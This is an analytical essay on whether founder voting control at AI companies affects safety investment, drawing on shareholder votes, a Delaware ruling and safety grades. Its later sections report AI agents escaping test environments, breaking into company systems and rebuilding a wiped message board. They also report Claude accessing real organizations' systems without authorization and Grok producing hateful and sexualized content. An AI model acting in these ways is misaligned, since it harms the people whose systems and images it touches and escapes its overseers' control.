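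The earlier study by Dyck and colleagues (2018) found the same for investors' formal power. Companies that required every director to win at least half the votes had environmental scores 8% to 10% higher. Most such rules made no clear difference at family-controlled companies, where outside votes rarely decide anything. The main exception was having a woman on the board, which was associated with scores 12% to 13% higher even at those companies. Who the family listens to may therefore matter more than the votes, though families that already care about the environment may also be more likely to appoint women.

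These results can be consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues, who tested only the last dollar of social spending. A well-run company may spend a lot on training, clean equipment and community relations because it is profitable, but refuse to fund a project that only the chief executive wants. Giving its shareholders more power would cut any such project but not the profitable spending. At a badly run company, shareholders with more power might demand more profitable social spending.

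The distinction matters for AI because the last dollar a company spends on social purposes isn't always the least useful to society. Cutting a month of safety testing may hurt the public much more than cutting a donation to the chief executive's old school, yet both cuts would look like better governance in this research.

### From social spending to AI safety

Safety investment is mostly technical work inside a company. A better test of dangerous model behavior may impress only a few specialists, so paying for one would probably bring a leader less praise than paying for a hospital wing that carries his name. The research on gifts therefore probably overstates how much a sheltered leader would spend on safety for the sake of praise. We could learn little about safety spending from the social ratings in these studies, because an agency that relies on public reports can't tell when a company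 has skipped a test. It might also give a company a higher rating for publishing a safety policy that its engineers ignore.

The quiet-life result may not apply to AI developers. They compete fiercely, and Musk, who has spent heavily on AI at SpaceX, doesn't appear to be avoiding effort. If a sheltered AI founder did want a quiet life, the public might benefit from fewer new data centers and slower releases. But he might also put off an argument with his engineers about a dangerous flaw.

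If Hettler and colleagues are right about the link between money and social ratings, controlling founders are more likely to protect social spending when there is plenty of cash for everything else they want. Safety work would then be better protected at Meta, which has large profits, than at SpaceX. Safety budgets would also be vulnerable in a bad year, even though investors couldn't order the cuts.

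The carbon study is the closest parallel because some safety measures are cheap and others mean giving up a lot of revenue. Suppose a safety team costs $200 million a year, and delaying a model by three months costs $5 billion in profit. A founder with 13% of the equity bears $26 million of the cost of the team and $650 million of the cost of the delay. If he values the team and the delay at $100 million each, he will fund the team and release the model on time. Families with strong environmental values behaved similarly. Their companies emitted less than others only where the cuts were probably cheap. A founder's funding of a safety team is therefore weak evidence that he would hold back a profitable model.

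## What investors in AI companies ask for

Large majorities of independent shareholders at Meta and Alphabet want equal votes, and a minority want more scrutiny of AI. These shareholders have not asked for cuts to safety spending, although the case for sheltering an AI founder rests on the assumption that investors would make such cuts if they had the votes. The investors who have pressed for spending cuts have mostly complained about how much the companies spend on building.

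### Taking the founders' votes out of the count

Official results at a founder-controlled company mostly show what the founder wants. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders cast about 4.96 billion votes for or against unification, and 26.5% were in favor. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of those votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, estimates what everyone else wanted by assuming that he voted against the proposal, as the board recommended, and subtracting his votes from that side. If F is the number of votes for a proposal, A the number against and Z the number Zuckerberg holds, support among the other shareholders (in billions of votes) is

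F / (F + A − Z) = 1.313 / (1.313 + 3.648 − 3.419) = 85%.

| Proposal at Meta in 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share an equal vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results for each share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
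| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights checks | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Meta's proxy statement lists 341,823,978 Class B shares and 639,347 Class A shares under Zuckerberg's control, which gives exactly the number of votes that the newsletter removed. The full vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) also support the assumption about how he voted. Nearly every Class B share was present at the meeting. No shareholder proposal got more than 1.35 billion votes in favor, and abstentions never exceeded 35 million, so he can't have cast all his votes for any of the proposals or abstained.

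Glass Lewis also found majority support for equal voting, but it describes support for publishing results by class as a near-majority, while the subtraction gives 65%. It doesn't explain its method, though it may have counted every share present at the meeting once, including Zuckerberg's. Support would then have been 47.6% for publishing results by class and 62.5% for equal voting. That calculation estimates the result if Zuckerberg had had one vote per share, and it treats shares that weren't voted as opposed.

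Alphabet's results are harder to adjust. Removing the 7.48 billion votes that Alphabet attributes to Page and Brin raises support for equal voting from 31.2% to 79%, and support for a report on AI data from 12.3% to 31%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) instead removes every Class B vote and finds 96% and 38% support. The estimates differ because other people, including director John Doerr, own about 88 million Class B shares with 878 million votes. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so outsiders can't tell how those people voted.

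Investors who want the power to remove a founder may not want to use it. In the same adjusted count, 79% of the other votes at Meta supported re-electing Zuckerberg to the board.

### Why support for AI proposals fell

According to Glass Lewis, AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won average support of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These official results include the founders' votes, which lower the figures for Alphabet and Meta. In 2026, shareholders at all three companies voted on similar proposals about data centers and climate goals. Support was 18.4% at Amazon, which has a single class of stock, 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Without the founders' votes, support was about 19% at Alphabet and 22% at Meta, so independent shareholders at the three companies seem to have held similar views.

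Average support probably fell most recently more because of new proposals than because investors changed their minds. Proposals that returned in 2026 got about as much support as before. Support for the AI data report went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Some of the newer proposals got very little support. A proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon got 0.001%, and one for a report on water use in AI development at Alphabet got 1.5%.

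The fall since 2024 looks more like a real loss of support. *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (Frerichs, 2026), a letter from the Illinois state treasurer to Meta's shareholders, estimates that 53.4% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's backed a 2024 proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI. By the same method, a majority also backed a report on child safety. At Alphabet in 2026, only about 24% of the votes other than the founders' backed a proposal on AI misinformation. The companies and the proposals' wording differ, so the comparison is rough.

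Low support for a particular proposal is weak evidence that investors don't care about the problem. A 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of its board's audit committee. It got 3.7% of the vote, or about 10% without the founders' votes. But Alphabet had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and Glass Lewis suggests that investors may also have worried about overloading audit committees. For example, if 60% of investors other than the founders wanted stronger oversight of AI, but five in six of those thought the audit committee shouldn't do it, the proposal would get 10% of their votes.

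Boards also argue that the reports would repeat what companies already publish. Meta's board made this argument against both the AI data report and the chatbot assessment. An investor who is worried about AI might still vote no because they agree with this argument.

Votes in favor are also weak evidence of how much profit investors would give up, because a report costs a company very little. The AI data proposal asked Meta to assess the risks of using data improperly, including risks to the public, and explain how it limits them. The chatbot proposal was about Meta's use of people's conversations with its AI to choose ads for them. None of the 2026 proposals at either company asked it to delay a model or spend more on testing for dangerous behavior.

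The votes give some evidence about which way investors lean. In 2024, most independent shareholders voted for reports on AI misinformation and child safety, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposals. In 2026, a conservative group's proposal asked Alphabet to report on the risks of politicized content moderation. Of the proposals on either ballot, this was the closest to a complaint that a company does too much to police harm, and it got less than 1% of the vote even with Class B shares excluded.

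### The metaverse letter and the cost of AI

The best-known investor campaign against Zuckerberg's spending was about virtual reality. In October 2022, Altimeter Capital, a technology hedge fund that owned 0.1% of Meta, published an open letter to him. Meta's stock had fallen by more than 60% since January (Botros, 2022). Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, complained of "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency," according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*.

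Gerstner wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce annual capital spending by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's planned network of virtual worlds. Altimeter estimated that this would double Meta's annual free cash flow to $40 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022). Gerstner did not object to AI, and he thought a much smaller metaverse budget would let investors "focus on the core business and the breakthroughs in AI," as quoted in Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022).

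Zuckerberg gave investors some of what they wanted. Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs that November, although falling revenue also gave it reason to cut costs. But he didn't give up the metaverse. Reality Labs, the division responsible for it, had an operating loss of $13.7 billion in 2022 and more than $19 billion in 2025. Its losses from 2022 through 2025 totaled about $67 billion, and Zuckerberg's share, based on his stake, was roughly $9 billion. At the 2026 meeting he told shareholders to expect a similar loss this year, according to Barchart (2026), and said most of the division's investment now goes to wearable devices such as AI glasses.

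Investors later began to object to AI spending as well. Meta's stock fell in October 2025, erasing $214 billion in market value. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the shareholders who proposed equal voting blamed the fall on alarm over "uncontrolled AI spending." Zuckerberg's stake lost about $29 billion, but he continued the AI buildout. Meta bought back no stock in that quarter or the next, and its finance chief told the 2026 meeting that AI was the company's highest priority for its capital.

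Alphabet's experience suggests that investors don't object to AI spending as such. Its capital spending rose by 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion, and its stock buybacks fell by 27%. Yet Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) gives its shareholders' one-year return as 126.4%. Boardroom Alpha's page on Meta gives a loss of 11.5%. Many things affect a stock's return, but one difference between the two companies is that Alphabet sells computing power to other businesses, and its cloud revenue rose by 36% in 2025. Zuckerberg told shareholders that much of the revenue from Meta's new infrastructure has yet to appear.

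None of these complaints was about the cost of safety. In 2022, Meta's board told shareholders about $5 billion of safety spending, but Gerstner's reported targets were staff costs, capital spending and the metaverse. That safety spending was for social media, where keeping a platform tolerable also helps to sell ads. Investors may be less patient with AI safety work that brings in no customers. They also can't object to safety costs that the accounts don't show separately.

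Investors' financial demands can affect safety even when no one mentions safety. Getting a company to build fewer data centers may slow the development of dangerous systems, while accepting the data centers and demanding a quick return gives managers a reason to release models sooner. A general staff cut, like the one Gerstner wanted, may also shrink safety teams, which bring in no revenue. The most useful test would be how investors respond when a company gives up billions of dollars of revenue to make a model safer, but the record at Meta and Alphabet includes no such case.

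### Investors who own the whole market

Some investors have a financial reason to want more safety than a founder does. A pension fund or index fund may own a little of almost every listed company, so it loses money when one company in its portfolio harms the others.

Suppose releasing an AI model early would earn Meta an extra $10 billion but cost other listed companies $30 billion through fraud and cyberattacks. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $500 million on its Meta stock and lose $1.5 billion on the rest, so it should want Meta to wait. Zuckerberg, whose fortune is nearly all in Meta, would gain about $1.35 billion from the early release.

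The difference is larger when a danger threatens the whole economy. Suppose all listed companies together are worth $100 trillion, and a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that destroys half of that value. The expected loss to investors as a group is $50 billion. If Meta is worth $1.5 trillion and the disaster would wipe it out, its expected loss is only $1.5 billion. A manager who thinks only about Meta's value would accept that risk for an extra $10 billion of profit, but an investor who owns the whole market would not.

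By this reasoning, founder control could reduce safety by keeping diversified investors from using their votes. Even the largest of them have few votes at these companies. BlackRock is listed with 7.2% of Meta's Class A shares but only 2.8% of the votes, and with 6.1% of Alphabet's Class A shares but only 2.5% of the votes.

### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, based a lawsuit on this argument, suing Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg, in the Delaware Court of Chancery. He argued that most of Meta's public shareholders are diversified, so the directors' duties to shareholders required them to consider how their decisions affected shareholders' whole portfolios. He accused Meta of raising its profits at the expense of the wider economy, citing press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems and that the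 company had changed Facebook's algorithm in a way that spread misinformation.

McRitchie also said that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock. Companies usually require directors to own stock so that they will care about the shareholders, and Meta required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 worth. McRitchie argued that their stock gave the directors a reason to favor Meta over its shareholders' other investments, so they should have to prove in court that their decisions were fair.

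Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Directors must therefore try to raise the company's own long-term value, within the law, even when most of its shareholders would be richer overall if it earned less. Laster found that earlier Delaware decisions had always taken this for granted.

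He called the harm that companies do to others "a serious concern" but thought corporate law was the wrong tool for it. Companies that disliked a stricter Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. Regulation is harder to avoid, and Delaware law supports it by forbidding directors to break the law knowingly, even when the profit would exceed the fine.

Laster also drew on scholars who see problems with the diversified-investor model. Richard Booth argued that it would be impractical, because a company's shareholders hold different portfolios and its managers can't serve them all. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock warned that serving a portfolio's interests can harm the public. For example, an investor who owns every company in an industry would gain if the companies all produced less and charged more.

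Kahan and Rock's warning applies awkwardly to AI. A fund that owns shares in several competing AI developers might want them to race less, which could give them more time for testing but also make their products more expensive. But the fund probably also owns shares in chipmakers, power companies and businesses that hope to save money with AI. Because it profits from rapid building too, diversification may make it want faster development.

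The ruling still allows companies some ways to protect others. Laster described three ways to write a duty to diversified investors into a company's charter, and he cited public benefit corporations, the form Anthropic uses, as a model for changing what directors must consider. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that directors without such a charter may still reduce the harm their companies do, though nobody can compel them to serve diversified investors. Shareholders can also vote for whatever suits their portfolios. Giving every Meta share an equal vote would therefore not change its directors' legal duty, but it would let diversified investors elect directors who share their concerns.

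### Why diversified investors may not press for safety

Funds that have a reason to act may still not do so. As of June 2023, institutions owned 75% of Meta's Class A stock, and many of them are legally required to diversify. If they voted in line with the portfolio argument, proposals to examine the risks of AI should do well when Zuckerberg's votes are excluded. Yet in 2026, two-thirds of the votes other than Zuckerberg's opposed the proposal for an AI data report. The proposal's poor wording may explain some of that opposition, but these investors are not pressing Meta hard on AI risks.

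Pacces thinks index funds are poorly equipped to judge one company's technology. They also have little incentive to get better at it, because they compete by charging low fees. If one fund paid experts to study a model and persuaded Meta to delay a dangerous release, rival funds would share the benefit without paying. A fund that owns 5% of the market gets back only 5 cents of each dollar it saves the market, and most of that goes to its clients.

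Short horizons weaken the argument further, especially for managers whose clients judge them every quarter. Even a patient investor also gives less weight to distant harm. If other companies' $30 billion loss in the earlier example came ten years later, an investor who requires a 10% annual return would value it at $11.6 billion today, still more than Meta's $10 billion gain. If it came after 15 years, it would be valued at $7.2 billion, so the investor would favor the early release.

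A portfolio's value also doesn't reflect most of what people care about. Suppose the early release did $100 billion of harm, but 95% of it was lost privacy, illness or deaths that never affected a listed company's profits. Investors who own the whole market would gain $10 billion on Meta and lose $5 billion elsewhere, so they would profit from the release even though the public would be far worse off. Spreading their money across more companies wouldn't change that, because most of the harm wouldn't affect the value of any of them.

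## What founder-controlled AI companies have done about safety

Independent reviewers give Anthropic the best safety grade of any large AI developer and xAI one of the worst, and founders now control both. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg could also spend heavily on safety without asking other shareholders. The safety records of these companies and their rivals are the most direct evidence on whether founders' voting control affects safety, but that evidence is limited and mostly predates the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic.

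### Safety grades and who controls the company

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, did not include Microsoft or Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is narrower but includes both. It scores 12 companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch (2025) scores practices as well as written policies, but its scores are more than a year old.

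| Who controls the company | Company | Safety index, July 2026 | Framework score | Governance part of framework score | Practice score, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | C (2.01) | 20% | 12% | 21% |
| Founder | Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 15% | 5% |
| Founder | SpaceX (xAI) | F (0.65) | 16% | 16% | 3% |
| Founders and mission trustees | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 49% | 27% |
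| Nonprofit | OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 35% | 17% |
| Dispersed shareholders | Microsoft | Not graded | 18% | 25% | 3% |
| Dispersed shareholders | Amazon | Not graded | 18% | 21% | Not graded |

The three companies that founders control without trustees scored lowest of the five in the safety index. This is weak evidence against founder control, because chance alone would put these three at the bottom one time in ten. Their scores also vary widely. Alphabet scored 1.36 points above xAI, a larger gap than the 1.14 points between the three companies' average and the higher average of Anthropic and OpenAI.

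The framework scores, by contrast, vary little among founder-controlled companies, which got 16% to 21%. Microsoft and Amazon, which ordinary shareholders control, both got 18%, so on this measure it makes little difference whether a founder or ordinary shareholders control a company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, which each have a body meant to protect a mission, did much better.

Although the totals were similar, the founder-controlled companies did better than Microsoft and Amazon at identifying risks, averaging 22% against 9%. But all three scored below each of the other four companies on governance, which covers who makes safety decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. Founder control could well have this effect, since a founder whom nobody can overrule has little reason to publish rules about who can challenge his decisions. If the rankings were random, these three would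 fill the bottom three places only one time in 35. However, Stelling and colleagues scored four areas, so finding such a pattern in one of them is less surprising.

The safety index is partly based on the assumption that a company's control structure affects its safety. One indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which helps Anthropic and OpenAI whatever they do in practice. That indicator is part of the governance grade, one of six in the overall score. Averaging the other five letter grades gives 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.54 for xAI. The companies rank in the same order as in the overall score, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrows to 0.12.

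Companies also get higher marks on all these scores for disclosing more. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised in its framework. They also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company weakened it in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and a survey, and xAI, for the first time, did not return the survey.

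Between the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, Meta's grade rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Zuckerberg and Musk had as much control at the end of this period as at the start, so their votes alone can't explain the changes. Some of xAI's fall may reflect the missing survey and new indicators for safety incidents and military use.

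AI companies have received poor grades for handling the largest risks, whatever type of owner they have. On preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F.

### Four companies weaken the same promise

AI companies' safety frameworks used to include a potentially very expensive promise to pause if a model came close to a dangerous level of capability and the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this promise. Founders controlled Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, while Anthropic had mission trustees and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI.

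Anthropic's retreat was the most explicit. On February 24, 2026, according to the newsletter post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it replaced its pause commitment with goals it called ambitious but nonbinding. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, so its investors may have welcomed the change, but the reason Kaplan gave was competition.

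Founder control doesn't protect a company from competitors. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion in profit if every developer paused, but $20 billion if it paused alone and rivals took its customers. A founder with 13% of the equity would bear $650 million of the first loss and $2.6 billion of the second. If he valued the pause at $1 billion, he would join a general pause but wouldn't pause alone, even if no shareholder could stop him.

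AI leaders' statements in September 2026 fit this example. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow improvements to its most advanced models and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman agreed and promised the same access. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the direction, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Musk has over 80% of the votes at SpaceX, so he could slow its AI work even if the other shareholders objected. But earlier calls for restraint from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all depended on several companies stopping together, and none of the three had offered to stop first.

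Whether a company has a written plan to halt development doesn't depend on its type of owner either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, found conditions for halting development in those of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not in those of xAI or Amazon. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that it was unclear who had the final say.

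### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google made its best-known AI commitment in June 2018, after about 4,000 employees signed a letter protesting Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the Maven contract expire. That October it also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

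On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledge. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Dropping the pledge cost Google no money directly and opened a market to it. Alphabet's stock fell about 7% the next day, but the company had also reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans for much higher capital spending, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pledge.

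Page and Brin held a majority of the votes both when Google made the pledge and when it broke it. Their control may have made it easier to turn down Pentagon work in 2018, but it also meant that no other shareholder could hold the company to the pledge later. Employees had pushed for the pledge and investors hadn't campaigned publicly to remove it, so the founders' votes didn't decide a dispute with shareholders in either year.

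Brin may also want fewer safeguards in some products. In a leaked memo to Google's Gemini staff, also from February 2025, he complained about "nanny products" with too many filters. He was writing about consumer products that refuse harmless requests, not about weapons or catastrophic risks. Still, the memo gives no evidence that Brin wants more caution than Alphabet's investors do, as defenders of founder control often assume of founders.

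The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google DeepMind, moved from banning military uses to seeking defense partnerships between 2024 and 2026. It also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the approval of top executives. Page and Brin could get the board to create a body with that power, and other shareholders could not stop them.

### Meta's models, chatbots and court losses

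Zuckerberg has changed his mind about how Meta should release its models. In 2024 he argued that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, made AI safer because many people could inspect it. But once the weights are public, the company can't withdraw a dangerous model or stop users from removing its safeguards. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, citing new safety concerns from more advanced AI. Meta then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

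Keeping the weights private may make Meta's models harder to misuse, but it isn't clear evidence that Meta gave anything up for safety. It also stops competitors from copying an expensive model and lets Meta charge for access. Shareholders hadn't forced the decision, and a hired chief executive could have made it for commercial reasons alone.

Meta first published its safety framework in February 2025. The framework describes how a disaster might happen in more detail than most, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of the 12 frameworks for modeling risks, 41%. The Future of Life Institute credits later versions for part of Meta's improvement, but it criticizes the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Nobody at Meta can outvote the founder, and staff who speak up are one of the few checks on him, so suppressing dissent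 may matter more there than elsewhere.

Some evidence about Zuckerberg's own decisions comes from a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of failing to protect children. According to internal documents the state filed in court, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could hold sexual conversations. Meta said the state had picked documents selectively. That same month, the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Meta gave up some use of a product, but it announced the suspension shortly before the trial.

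Meta lost two cases about children in March 2026. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said their apps had harmed her. The damages in her case were $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The New Mexico penalty was less than two days of Meta's operating profit in 2025, and Zuckerberg's share of the penalty, based on his stake, was about $51 million. The verdicts matter more as a guide to what thousands of similar claims might cost.

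Child safety is also the issue on which Zuckerberg's votes most clearly affected a result. In 2024 they defeated a proposal for a child safety report that most of the other shareholders' votes supported. The report wouldn't have required Meta to change its products, and the jury evidence covered conduct from before that vote. But in this dispute investors asked for more attention to safety and the founder refused, which is the opposite of what defenders of founder control predict.

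### Grok and xAI's safety staff

xAI has had several public failures with its chatbot Grok, which also runs on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. That July, after the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler. xAI apologized and removed the instruction.

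Around the end of 2025, users had Grok digitally undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. CNN reported that Musk had objected to stricter limits on Grok's images before the scandal, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before it.

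The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI by June 2026, and found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Stelling and colleagues say that a draft of xAI's safety framework set numerical limits for dangerous capabilities, which the final version left out. Before the final version, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's limits.

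Musk controlled xAI throughout, but he didn't need his votes to overrule investors. In January 2026, while the image scandal was in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its backers could have withheld the money. The restrictions on images came after regulators and the public objected. Investors with equal votes might not have been any stricter than Musk.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, so xAI's failing grade applies to a company that had never had public shareholders. The grade is evidence of Musk's priorities, but it doesn't show how he behaves when dual-class shares protect him from public shareholders who want something else.

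### Anthropic before the founders had their share

On February 26, 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude. He wanted to keep limits on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The company lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits.

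The $200 million contract was small, equal to about one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion for the quarter. The government's hostility was a bigger risk. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were pressing the company to calm the dispute. This is the closest any of these companies has come to the situation that defenders of founder control describe, in which leaders keep a costly safety limit while investors worry about the damage.

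Anthropic's founders had no voting majority when the company refused the Pentagon, dropped the pause commitment and earned its grade in July. The share carrying 50.1% of the votes didn't exist yet, so it had no effect on any of these events. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, says the company would issue that share immediately before completing its IPO. Trading began on November 19.

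The refusal also doesn't show that Anthropic's military work was safe. The institute's reviewers criticized the company's "questionable military engagements," including a reported link to a strike on an Iranian school that killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude in that case, but that this wouldn't have crossed Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

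Two further measures in October 2026 came before the share existed. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. It eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. On October 9 Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes tests less realistic and slows research, though it probably costs little revenue. It also reduces the risk of another embarrassing incident shortly before an IPO, so shareholders had reason to support it.

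On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto them, so it gives up some secrecy and risks bad publicity. The evaluators can warn the public but can't stop a release. By October the founders could expect to get their voting share soon, which they couldn't have counted on in the same way in February, and this may have made them more willing to invite criticism.

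Anthropic's prospectus is less bold about safety than the company's public statements. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He says Anthropic will keep the embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. It is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against its mission, which leaves managers free to decide how much of shareholders' returns to give up for that mission.

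Anthropic's prospectus devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The prospectus says the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies write such warnings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings may still help a founder who later delays a model, because investors can't easily claim they weren't warned. But they aren't an investment in safety, and they don't commit Anthropic to any delay.

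### Pauses without a controlling founder

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, although no founder controls its votes. In May, engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic but did not understand what it meant. An audit in July found that AI agents in training and testing had got around network restrictions and broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, and that the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

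In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses are the clearest recent cases of a large developer halting its main research for safety, because they delayed OpenAI's most valuable work and probably left expensive computers idle, and they did not lead to an investor revolt.

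Nothing public suggests that the nonprofit foundation's safety committee ordered either pause. OpenAI's managers appear to have stopped the work themselves, which managers at almost any company could do. They also had a business reason to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or a government order. Anthropic responded to a similar problem by cutting off internet access. The danger the two companies had just discovered seems to explain their responses better than their different systems of control do.

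OpenAI's managers can also override its internal safety advisers, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. The committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but until it does so in a dispute, nobody can tell whether its decision would survive the kind of staff and investor reaction that brought Altman back in 2023.

Microsoft and Amazon offer less evidence, partly because both rely heavily on other companies' models. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code for its own models on September 14, 2026, and invited comments for six weeks. Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule on shutdown but ask who at the company would decide to shut a model down. Publishing a draft code costs little, so it doesn't show how Microsoft's shareholders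 would react to an expensive delay.

### Other explanations for the differences

The comparison covers only seven companies, so one unusual founder can change the result. Without xAI, the average index score for companies that founders control without trustees rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Anthropic is now founder-controlled, and counting it that way would put founder-controlled companies at both the top and the bottom of the index.

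The effects of founders' beliefs are especially hard to separate from the effects of their control. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they set up the trust themselves. The trust and the good grades may both come from their concern about AI. If so, a less concerned company that adopted the same trust wouldn't get the same grades. But a founder's stated concern doesn't reliably predict good grades. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, yet the institute's reviewers later gave his AI company a failing grade.

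The companies' products also differ, so a founder who cared only about profit would probably choose different safeguards at each one. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or damage their systems, so much of its safety work pays for itself. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, and a chatbot that keeps people talking can help sell ads even when the conversation is bad for them. Grok draws users to a social network where shocking content spreads quickly.

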